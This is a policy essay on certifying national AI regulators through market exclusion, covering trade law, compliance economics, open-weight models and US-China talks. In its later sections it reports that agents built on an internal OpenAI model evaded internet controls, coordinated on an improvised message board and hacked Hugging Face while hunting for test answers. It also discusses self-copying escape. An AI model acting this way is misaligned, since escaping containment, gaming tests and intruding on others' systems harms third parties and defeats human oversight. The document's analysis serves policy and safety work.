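Companies don't always disclose where a model came from. In March 2026 the American software company Cursor launched a coding model without mentioning that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed this after a user spotted Kimi's name in an identifier.

An inspector who has both sets of weights can check for an exact copy by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from the files. Changing a single weight changes the hash, but a statistical comparison of the weights can still reveal a lightly retrained copy. This comparison becomes less reliable as the retraining gets heavier, and a company can dispute what a similarity means.

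Without the weights, the inspector can look for unusual behaviour that a model shares with the one it may have been copied from. In 2024 a team of Stanford students released a model that resembled one from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The Chinese developers showed that the students' model could read ancient characters from bamboo strips and made mistakes similar to those of their own model, which had learned the skill from material they had never published. The students apologised and withdrew their model. Developers could plant such fingerprints deliberately, although a copier who knew about them could try to remove them through further training.

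Distillation is harder to prove from the finished model, because the copier trains new weights on another model's answers. The original developer may find suspicious use in its logs, as in the American allegations against Chinese companies, but it has an interest in the result. It is also unclear how a ban should treat distilled models. If a certified French company trained a model on an uncertified model's answers, the French regulator could still test the new model, so barring it would do little for safety.

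### Would trade law allow it?

Trager and colleagues argue that these restrictions are, on the face of it, compatible with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, though they acknowledge some debate about whether the rules apply to AI at all. If the rules do apply, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services, so a car with a built-in model might fall under GATT and a chatbot under GATS.

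Both agreements let governments restrict trade where necessary to protect life or health. The restriction must not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries, or serve as disguised protection for domestic companies. To decide whether a measure is necessary, WTO judges weigh the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim, how severely it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

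Trager and colleagues expect well-designed controls to survive a legal challenge if they reduce the risks. The evasions described above therefore weaken the legal case for a ban as well as the practical one. Banning a foreign chatbot contributes less to safety if the same model is free to download. The case for banning the brakes is even weaker, because the importing country could test them instead. A ban would put pressure on the foreign government but would be hard to justify as necessary for drivers' safety.

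A dispute over shrimp is probably the best guide to how the WTO would judge such a ban. The United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but ruled against the way the ban was applied. The United States had demanded essentially the same programme from every country, negotiated seriously with only some of them, and given those it refused no proper hearing. It had also turned away shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets because the boats came from uncertified countries. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld a revised version that accepted comparable programmes and let in shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets from uncertified countries.

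An IAIO could probably meet most of those demands, since it would let states choose their own legal methods. The last is harder to meet, because a careful developer in a country with a bad regulator might argue that members should test its model instead of banning it. Members could reply that one test before release can't replace continuing supervision. That is a good answer for a hosted model that changes every month, but a weaker one for a fixed product.

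Governments might prefer the security exceptions, which allow a state to take action "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. But in a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel ruled that panels can check whether the required circumstances exist, such as war or another emergency in international relations. A permanent scheme for grading every country's AI regulator doesn't look much like an emergency measure. Invoking national security against a friendly country because its regulator is short of staff would also be odd.

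The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives more support to restrictions on goods. It permits technical rules for purposes such as safety and national security, and favours rules based on international standards, which Trager and colleagues suggest the IAIO could supply. However, in a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the Appellate Body ruled that a body countries could join only by invitation was not an international standardising body. If a few like-minded governments founded the IAIO and chose who else could join, its standards might not qualify as international standards.

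Even an open body could protect its founders' companies. The founders could write standards around tests that their own developers already run, or set documentation rules that only a rich country can afford to enforce. The November chip rule shows how easily a security measure can also give some companies a commercial advantage. Gayed recommends Nvidia's shares partly because the rule exempts companies with American headquarters from the new licences in the five listed countries, as long as they file monthly reports. There may be a sound security reason for trusting American companies more, but their competitors in Singapore could reasonably doubt it.

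A country shows good faith most clearly by holding its own companies to the rules it applies to foreign ones. The United States lost part of a case over online gambling in 2005 because it could not show that it applied its ban on foreign betting sites equally to American companies taking bets on horse races. An IAIO member that barred uncertified foreign models while letting its own developers release models without review would have the same difficulty defending its ban.

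Winning such a case may not help the excluded country much, because the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. A government that loses can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved, unless both sides have joined a substitute arrangement, as the EU and China have. A country wrongly denied a certificate would therefore depend mostly on the IAIO's own appeals procedure, which nobody has designed yet.

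## Whether AI gives states aviation's reasons to comply

Even a ban that would survive a WTO challenge achieves little if the excluded country's government would rather lose the sales than fix its regulator. In aviation, governments that stood to lose valuable routes have usually fixed their regulators eventually. The aviation lawyers David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz, who wrote a chapter on ICAO for Microsoft, found strong safety, security and financial incentives to apply its standards. Most of these incentives are weaker for AI.

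### Aviation's motives, one at a time

A scheduled international flight needs permission from the country where it lands, so an airline starts with no access abroad and its government has to ask for it. An online AI service is available by default almost everywhere outside China, so a government that wants to keep it out has to act first, give reasons and face complaints from people who already use it.

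Aircraft also share the sky, which gives governments a more urgent reason to follow common rules. On 1 July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller had told the Russian crew to descend when the aircraft's collision-avoidance systems told them to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. ICAO's rules had not been clear enough that pilots should follow the system over the controller, and ICAO rewrote them the next year. A country that trained its pilots to follow the controller instead would endanger its own passengers, so governments have good reason to follow the common rule even without audits.

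AI models don't operate in anything like shared airspace, so a French developer and a Brazilian one can test their models to different standards without either model working any worse. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) distinguishes technical interoperability, which lets systems connect, from regulatory interoperability, which is deliberate overlap between countries' rules. Aviation needs a good deal of both. AI companies have achieved much of the technical kind on their own. Anthropic published a protocol for connecting models to other software in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google announced support for it the following spring, but a model that uses the protocol may still be unsafe.

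This could change if AI agents from different companies start to trade and make contracts with each other on a large scale, because each company will then want a reliable way to find out who is responsible for the agent it is dealing with.

Nearly every country has an airline it wants other countries to admit, and can offer to admit theirs in return. China has written this bargain into law. Article 181 of its Civil Aviation Law, which Trager and colleagues cite, recognises foreign certificates and crew licences on the same condition as the Chicago Convention. But few countries have a frontier AI developer, and the rest gain little from having their regulators' approvals recognised abroad, because they have no frontier models of their own to approve.

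Airliner crashes are widely reported, and passengers may then avoid the airline or even the country. Trager and colleagues cite a Russian charter flight that broke up over the Sinai desert in October 2015 after leaving the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh. All 224 people on board died, and British officials suspected a bomb. Britain stopped flights to the resort within days and did not allow them again until 2019.

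AI failures are easier to miss than plane crashes. The victim of a fraud may never learn that a model wrote the message, and the Australian government found out about the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it. Failures also don't seem to put many people off using AI. The World Internet Conference counted about 400 documented AI risk incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. The increase partly reflects heavier use and more press coverage, but AI use kept growing throughout. Governments have reacted more than customers have. By September 2026, reports of rogue AI agents were on the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*.

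The major powers also gain little from each other's air accidents. Ho and colleagues think these powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced AI too, but expect monitoring across geopolitical divides to be very difficult. A rule that delays a dangerous model may also delay a useful one, which a government may want before its rivals have it.

That leaves money as the motive on which an IAIO would have to rely most.

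### When compliance pays

Suppose a country's AI industry earns $10 billion a year. Meeting the IAIO's standards would cost $1 billion a year, and the government sees a 50 per cent chance that other countries will shut its industry out if it doesn't comply. If it cares only about money, it should comply when:

chance of exclusion × foreign revenue > cost of complying

- With 30 per cent of its revenue abroad, the country has $3 billion at stake. The expected loss is 0.5 × $3 billion, or $1.5 billion, so it complies.
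- With 10 per cent abroad, it has $1 billion at stake. The expected loss is $0.5 billion, so it does not.

Complying breaks even when 20 per cent of revenue comes from abroad. When only 10 per cent does, even certain exclusion would cost no more than complying, so a firmer threat would not be enough.

Revenue also overstates the loss, because companies that lose customers save the cost of serving them. If they save 40 cents for every dollar of lost sales, the country with $3 billion at stake can expect to lose $0.9 billion, and it no longer complies.

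The calculation assumes that a state that complies will not be excluded, but the IAIO's certificate would not guarantee market access. If certification only cut the chance of exclusion from 50 to 40 per cent, the country with $3 billion at stake would be spending $1 billion to reduce its expected loss by $0.3 billion.

The other countries must also be willing to do without the product. When a government bans a foreign airline, passengers can usually fly with another one, often from their own country. A foreign AI model may be harder to replace. Suppose one is worth $5 billion a year to a country's businesses. If the best certified alternative is worth $4.5 billion, a ban costs the country $0.5 billion a year. If the alternative is worth only $2 billion, the ban costs $3 billion a year, and the government will want convincing evidence that the model is dangerous or that the ban will soon make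 its home country comply. The most capable models are the hardest to replace and may also be the most dangerous, so the threat of exclusion could be weakest for the models that most need oversight.

Certifying whole jurisdictions makes this worse. If a government banned one American developer, that developer's customers could switch to several close substitutes, but if it banned all American developers, customers would lose most of the leading closed models. If the exporting country with $3 billion at stake decides that its customers can't do without its models, it may put the chance of exclusion at 20 per cent instead of 50, which lowers its expected loss to $0.6 billion. Making refusal a condition of IAIO membership would make members more likely to act, but it wouldn't reduce what they lose by banning the models.

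### Why many states might refuse

Even supporters of international standards see strong reasons for states not to comply. Ho and colleagues worry that the geopolitical benefits of AI may make states reluctant to regulate it adequately, and that arguments about national competitiveness may grow stronger as AI improves. Trager and colleagues warn that competition can push companies and states to take greater risks. A government that fears losing its lead will count delay as a cost of complying. If it values that delay at another $1 billion a year, complying costs $2 billion, and even the country with an expected loss of $1.5 billion refuses.

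A lead in AI also has military value, so a government can object to AI rules on security grounds, which it could not do for airline maintenance rules. The IAIO would not regulate military AI, but armed forces use models that civilian companies develop, so rules that slow those companies may also slow military AI. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called American companies' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

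Large countries can also do without foreign customers more easily. China's official internet information centre reported that the country had 515 million users of generative AI by June 2025, which is more than the population of the EU.

Excluded countries may be able to turn to a rival bloc. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, in July 2026. It also described a Chinese consensus that further American controls would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. The World Internet Conference also argues that technology controls have not stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. That conclusion suits China, but Bessent gave it some support when he said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own. He thought China was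 probably many years behind, however.

### What might persuade them

Almost no country can run an AI industry on domestic supplies alone. Even the United States relies on factories in Taiwan for most of its best AI chips, and those factories rely on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Ho and colleagues point out that a small number of countries dominate cloud computing and the chip supply chain, and suggest that access to computing power could depend on taking part in an international regime.

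Adding chips to the calculation can reverse the result. Suppose the country with only $1 billion of foreign revenue also needs imported chips to earn $2 billion at home. If it would lose both sources of revenue together, its expected loss rises from $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion, and it complies.

Foreign customers can also matter even to companies with a large home market. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of its Claude models came from outside the United States. Much of that use may bring in little money, but a company with so many foreign users has a reason to care what foreign governments think of its home regulator.

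Companies also want common rules for their own convenience. Faveri and colleagues, who received funding from Google's charitable arm, say firms are unsure which standards to follow. They cite collections of more than 200 American AI laws and regulations and more than 1,400 international standards related to AI. Microsoft complains that even minor differences between national rules are burdensome.

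In August 2025 OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. This is close to how recognition works in aviation. The AIA, the American aerospace manufacturers' trade association, wants similar recognition for AI in aircraft, with regulators accepting each other's safety findings so that a manufacturer can design in one jurisdiction and sell everywhere.

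A single set of rules could still be weak. Some of the AI companies that complain about conflicting rules have lobbied Washington to override state AI laws. They might support an IAIO if its rules replaced 50 sets of requirements, but oppose it if they had to follow its rules as well as the existing ones.

### The Brussels effect

A large market can spread its rules abroad without any international body. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the home of the EU's main institutions. Companies may follow an EU rule everywhere because doing so is cheaper than making two versions of a product, and other governments may copy the rule into their own laws.

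Trager and colleagues consider the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the clearest example. They report that Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft adopted EU privacy policy to keep access to the European market, and that the law influenced government regulation in at least 120 countries. Some of those countries already had privacy laws, so their regulation is not entirely due to the GDPR.

AI developers can't easily train a separate frontier model for Europe because training costs too much, so a developer that tests a model to satisfy the EU has also tested the model it sells in Kenya. But it can easily vary the filters, features and release date from country to country. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung argued in 2022 that parts of the EU's AI rules would probably spread beyond the EU, and later events partly support this.

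In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies can also treat Europe separately. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, barred people and companies based in the EU from using them directly. The frontier AI laws of California and New York came later and, like the code, require safety plans and incident reports, but the lawmakers may have been following the companies' earlier promises as much as the EU. The EU has postponed most of its own rules on high-risk systems, which gives other countries less to copy.

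The Brussels effect both helps and hinders jurisdictional certification. Because the EU judges the company and its model rather than its home country, the home government has one less reason to set up a regulator. But a company that already tests its models for Europe has less to fear from a similar law at home. Suppose compliance costs $1 billion, and companies have already spent $0.6 billion of that on meeting European rules. Complying would then cost another $0.4 billion, and even the country with an expected loss of $0.5 billion would comply.

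### The United States and China

Trump and Xi agreed at a May 2026 summit to start official talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described the September round as the two countries' first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. After Xi visited Washington that month, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the term both leaders had agreed to use for AI.

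The US government wants to talk with China about AI but doesn't want common rules. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). When Trump and Xi next met, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global AI regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump objected that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

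The United States has a reason to comply because its companies have plenty of foreign revenue to lose, but it has little reason to expect exclusion from foreign markets. Its customers would struggle to replace so many leading models at once and would have to worry about American retaliation. The threat would be more serious if the EU, Japan, India and Britain acted together and had certified models nearly as good as the American ones. American officials might also accept standards they had helped to write, as they did for aviation.

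China's position is almost the reverse. Its leaders call for international cooperation, but a certificate would bring its AI developers little money. They publish the weights of many of their best models, so they earn less from users abroad. The United States also restricts chip sales to China, and a better Chinese regulator would not remove its reasons for doing so. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls were still unresolved after the meeting. China would have much more to lose if other countries also refused machines that contain uncertified AI. Customs officers can stop cars more easily than apps, and China exported almost six million vehicles in 2024.

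American and Chinese interests overlap most in an emergency. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that mistrustful governments could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. It also argues that neither country benefits if AI helps small groups misuse biology. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese network on its own, Washington would want Beijing to believe it was an accident, and Beijing would want the same if the roles were reversed. This is AI's closest parallel to two aircraft on a collision course, because both sides need a common procedure even if they agree on nothing else. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman, who has taken part in unofficial talks with Tsinghua University, describes the relationship as based on mutual interest, not trust.

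So far, the incident channel lacks such a procedure. Stan pointed out that the White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Annex 13 specifies both for air accidents. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up, the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process".

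The two sides would also need to send delegates with similar expertise. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the American delegation consisted of technical experts, while the Chinese one included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw those talks mostly as a way to steady relations, whereas the United States saw them as a way to manage risk. Even well-run talks would not commit either government to letting foreigners assess its AI regulator.

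### Smaller states

A small country with a successful AI developer has much stronger reasons to comply. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, for example, can't grow very large on domestic customers alone. Suppose a country's AI industry earns $1 billion a year, 70 per cent of it abroad, and again faces a 50 per cent chance of exclusion. The expected loss is $350 million a year. Britain's AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million in 2025, so the country could fund a good regulator for less than it would expect to lose.

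Most countries have no frontier developer and would comply mainly to secure AI imports. Ho and colleagues suggest offering participating countries access to advanced AI, possibly from an international public-private partnership. They also note that many states that are not full members of FATF follow its money-laundering standards because they see doing so as in their own interest. Small governments can also use their purchasing to reward good behaviour without banning anything. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for common technical standards for AI, recommends that governments buying AI favour suppliers that meet those standards.

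A country with hardly any AI companies loses little by regulating them, but it could lose a great deal by refusing foreign AI. If the United States and China both stayed outside the IAIO, a country such as Kenya might do better to stay out too and buy AI from both.

Most of the countries that called for mandatory testing in September 2026 earn little revenue from frontier AI, so common tests would cost them little. They would lose far more by barring their companies from using American models if the United States refused those tests, and none of them appears to have promised to do that.

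## Harms that exclusion from markets cannot prevent

An AI model can hurt people in a country where nobody has bought or used it, so certified states would still be at risk even if they kept out all AI from uncertified ones, with no VPNs, smuggling or false labels. In aviation, exclusion solves most of the problem for the states that impose it, because a badly maintained airliner that may not enter India is unlikely to hurt anyone there.

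The threat of exclusion can still help prevent harm if fear of losing sales leads a government to supervise its developers properly. But once a model is causing harm, a ban only takes it away from customers, who don't include many of the people who could do the most damage.

### Published and stolen weights

If a developer in an uncertified state publishes a model's weights, even a perfectly enforced ban in certified states cannot stop a criminal elsewhere from downloading the model and using it against people in those states. The threat of exclusion might persuade the developer's government to require tests before publication. But a company that gives its model away has less foreign revenue to lose than one that sells access, so the threat is weaker for published models, which cannot be recalled if they prove dangerous.

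How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI compares them on an index of general ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a similar index for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports hacking tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looks at the length of tasks models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days open models took to reach scores that closed ones already had.

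| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Benchmark scores | 93 days for the best open model |

The estimates use different methods, but all fall between about three and seven months. Mozilla campaigns for open models and may want the gap to look small, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's. AISI had earlier found a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so open models seem to have caught up somewhat on hacking since then.

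In one of AISI's tests, a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a closed model less than seven months older. Nobody was defending the network, so a well-run company would be harder to attack. Safeguards hardly slowed the testers down. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of the shorter hacking tasks, they tried again. A full run against the network cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro and $85 with Opus 4.5, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

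AISI cautions that these results don't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. If open models do match it, a government that has kept a dangerous closed model out of its market may have only a few months before criminals abroad can download a similar model.

Certified states would also be a source of open models. Raschka puts Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon, 177 days behind the leading closed models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. The IAIO would therefore need a rule on when certified states may let their own developers publish weights.

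If a model is stolen, the decision is no longer the developer's. In 2023, Trager and colleagues judged that determined states, and possibly others, could steal AI systems. They also point out that anyone who gets hold of a model can copy it exactly and carry it on an ordinary storage device. At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Excluding a state from the market gives it more reason to steal the best models, because it can't buy access to them. It also has no certificate to lose if the theft is discovered, whereas a certified state might lose its own. Exclusion does nothing to limit the damage after a theft, since the thief can use a model without selling it.

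### Attacks from abroad

Keeping Russian airlines out of Europe did nothing to stop Russian interference with aircraft navigation. Banning a country's AI products would likewise not stop people there from carrying out attacks with AI, because such attacks can reach people who have never bought any. Since April 2025 the FBI has recorded messaging campaigns in which AI-generated voices imitate senior American officials to get money, information or access to accounts, according to the World Internet Conference. Before Ireland's presidential election that year, a fake video falsely announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn.

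Market exclusion might prevent some fraud if certification required developers to monitor the models they host for it, but the monitoring would not cover anyone running an open model at home.

Nobody has a good count of these harms. Using the OECD's monitor, the World Internet Conference found about 2,700 incidents and hazards in media reports from 2024, about 4,600 from 2025 and more than 4,600 from the first eight months of 2026. A year earlier, it had used the same monitor and reported more than 7,900 for 2024. A total that can change this much with the method is weak evidence of how fast the harm is growing.

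Biological weapons are the worst case, because a pathogen can cross a border even if no AI system does. In April 2026 an international group of experts meeting in London warned that AI is getting better at helping people design pathogens, which reduces the expertise a person needs to misuse biology. The evidence so far comes mainly from tests and expert judgement, not from attacks. AISI's comparison of open and closed models covers only hacking, so it can't show how far open models trail closed ones in biology. But users can remove open models' safeguards in biology too, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out.

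The threat of exclusion could lead a government to require tests for biological risks before a model is released, which would be valuable. But the threat would have to work on nearly every government with a capable developer, because one published model could be enough to help someone start an outbreak. Banning the model would not stop a disease that was already spreading.

### Models that nobody sells

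The model mainly responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI used only internally and did not sell, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). During a hacking test with reduced safeguards, agents running on the model got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, shared information through an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for test answers. They also got into systems used by a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account on another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

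OpenAI's Medicare breach also involved an internal agent. The World Internet Conference reports that badly configured test environments at Anthropic let models reach and affect outside systems in three incidents. An import ban could not have prevented any of these incidents, because the models were never imported as products.

The threat of exclusion could still influence companies that keep some models internal but sell others abroad. The licence that Trager and colleagues sketch applies to training a model as well as releasing it, so a certified state would have to supervise internal models too. But foreign assessors would struggle to find out about a model that a company had never announced. Exclusion would also put no commercial pressure on a state laboratory that sells nothing.

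The proposal deliberately leaves out military AI, so exclusion from markets would do nothing about it. This is a large omission. Trager and colleagues partly acknowledge it, warning that competition can be much fiercer between armed forces than between companies, and that countries behind the leaders may have the strongest incentives to cut corners on safety. The exemption would also let a government move a risky project into its defence ministry and keep its certificate.

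A system that escapes its operators' control might have no seller to punish or customers to protect. OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open ones, to have similar abilities soon. If a model copied itself to rented servers in several countries, those countries would need to find the copies and switch them off. The threat of lost sales may make developers more careful about containment, but once a system has escaped, excluding it from markets can't help stop it.

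### How exclusion can make matters worse

A government that has already lost its market access has less reason to comply than one that is about to lose it. Take again the country with $3 billion a year at stake abroad and compliance costs of $1 billion, which complied when it faced a 50 per cent chance of exclusion. After exclusion, complying pays only if:

chance of readmission × $3 billion > $1 billion

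The chance of readmission must be better than one in three. If the industry then replaced half of its lost sales with customers in other excluded countries, readmission would add only $1.5 billion, and the chance would have to be better than two in three. The IAIO would therefore need to readmit countries promptly once they fixed their regulators, and members would have to avoid adding political conditions.

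The excluded country may build a separate industry. The World Internet Conference argues that export controls and technological blockades make countries less able and less willing to take part in global AI governance. The argument suits China, but the effect is plausible. Low prices would help such an industry find customers. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's strategy of focusing on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. The certified states would also know less about what the excluded country was building, because its companies would no longer need to answer questions from those states' regulators.

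Bans can also take useful tools away from defenders. During the July break-in, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model running on its own computers, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). If China had been uncertified and the ban fully enforced, Hugging Face could not have used that model.

### What could fill the gaps

Controls on chips and computing power reach some developers that exclusion from markets misses, including state laboratories and armed forces. Trager and colleagues consider computing power probably the easiest input to control internationally, because two people can't use the same chip at once, as they can an algorithm. They suggest a register of specialised chips, each with a unique identity number, which could help an international body find out who owns large amounts of computing power. Export rules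 like the American ones can then slow an excluded country's training of new models.

These controls do much less about models that already exist. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token it writes, compared with six per token in training. The computing used to train a model on 15 trillion tokens could therefore produce:

15 trillion × 6 ÷ 2 = 45 trillion tokens

About 45 trillion tokens is enough for 90 billion fraudulent messages of 500 tokens each. A criminal with stolen or published weights needs only a tiny fraction of the chips that the developer used. Better algorithms may also let teams with older chips train dangerous models.

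Security rules deal with theft more directly. The proposed licences would require companies and data centres to protect weights from thieves, and the same precautions would make it harder for a model to copy itself to outside computers. After the July incident, OpenAI said it was creating more isolated test environments and tightening access to weights. Security rules cannot protect weights that a developer chooses to publish. For those, AISI suggests audits, limits on access and measures during training, but warns that no current approach guarantees safety.

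Liability works when the company responsible has money and the victims can be identified. It could make OpenAI pay for damage that an internal model did to Hugging Face, even though OpenAI never sold the model. Trager and colleagues want new penalties for irresponsible development and release, because people harmed by AI may struggle to establish the right to sue under existing American law. But courts can do little about an anonymous fraudster or a foreign army, and no developer could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

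Governments can limit the damage after an accident by alerting each other, but they can pass on only what somebody has recognised and reported. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect its own agents with it until 20 July. Before then, US officials could not have told another government whose agents were responsible. In late May, however, an OpenAI team had noticed an agent with forbidden internet access. A security alert followed on 27 June, Axios reports, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue. A duty to report near misses would probably have helped more than a hotline between governments.

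Early reports can also be incomplete. The 21 July entry in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) recorded that nobody had stolen customer data. OpenAI's account in August added that the agents had obtained some private data and login credentials. Both accounts may be right, but another government deciding how to protect its own systems would want the fuller one.

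Defences in the receiving state are the only supplement to market exclusion that works regardless of who made the model or its legal status. Companies can fix software flaws, banks can delay suspicious transfers, and health services can watch for unusual outbreaks. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time in which defenders can use the best closed systems to prepare. A few months is enough to repair many software flaws, but probably not to replace a hospital's old computers or build a laboratory that can identify a new pathogen. Poorer countries may be unable to do much of this without help.

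### Is partial coverage worth having?

Trager and colleagues reply that slow progress on military AI is no reason to delay rules for civilian AI. They expect the serious risks to appear first at private companies, which lead the field. They cite estimates that American companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. Armed forces also build on civilian technology, so civilian safety rules may indirectly improve military systems. Governments could also test ways of monitoring AI on companies before negotiating similar monitoring of armed forces.

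The threat of exclusion gives governments a good reason to regulate commercial AI, because the companies that train the most capable models mostly want to sell them abroad. Those companies are also where new dangers are likely to appear. An excluded country might still publish a comparable model a few months later, but the delay would be useful if other countries used it to repair their systems.

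The argument weakens if companies keep their most capable models for themselves. A developer that used a model only for its own research could avoid a ban on sales while still exposing other people to an accident. The argument would hold only if regulators inspected models from the start of training, including those a company never intended to sell.
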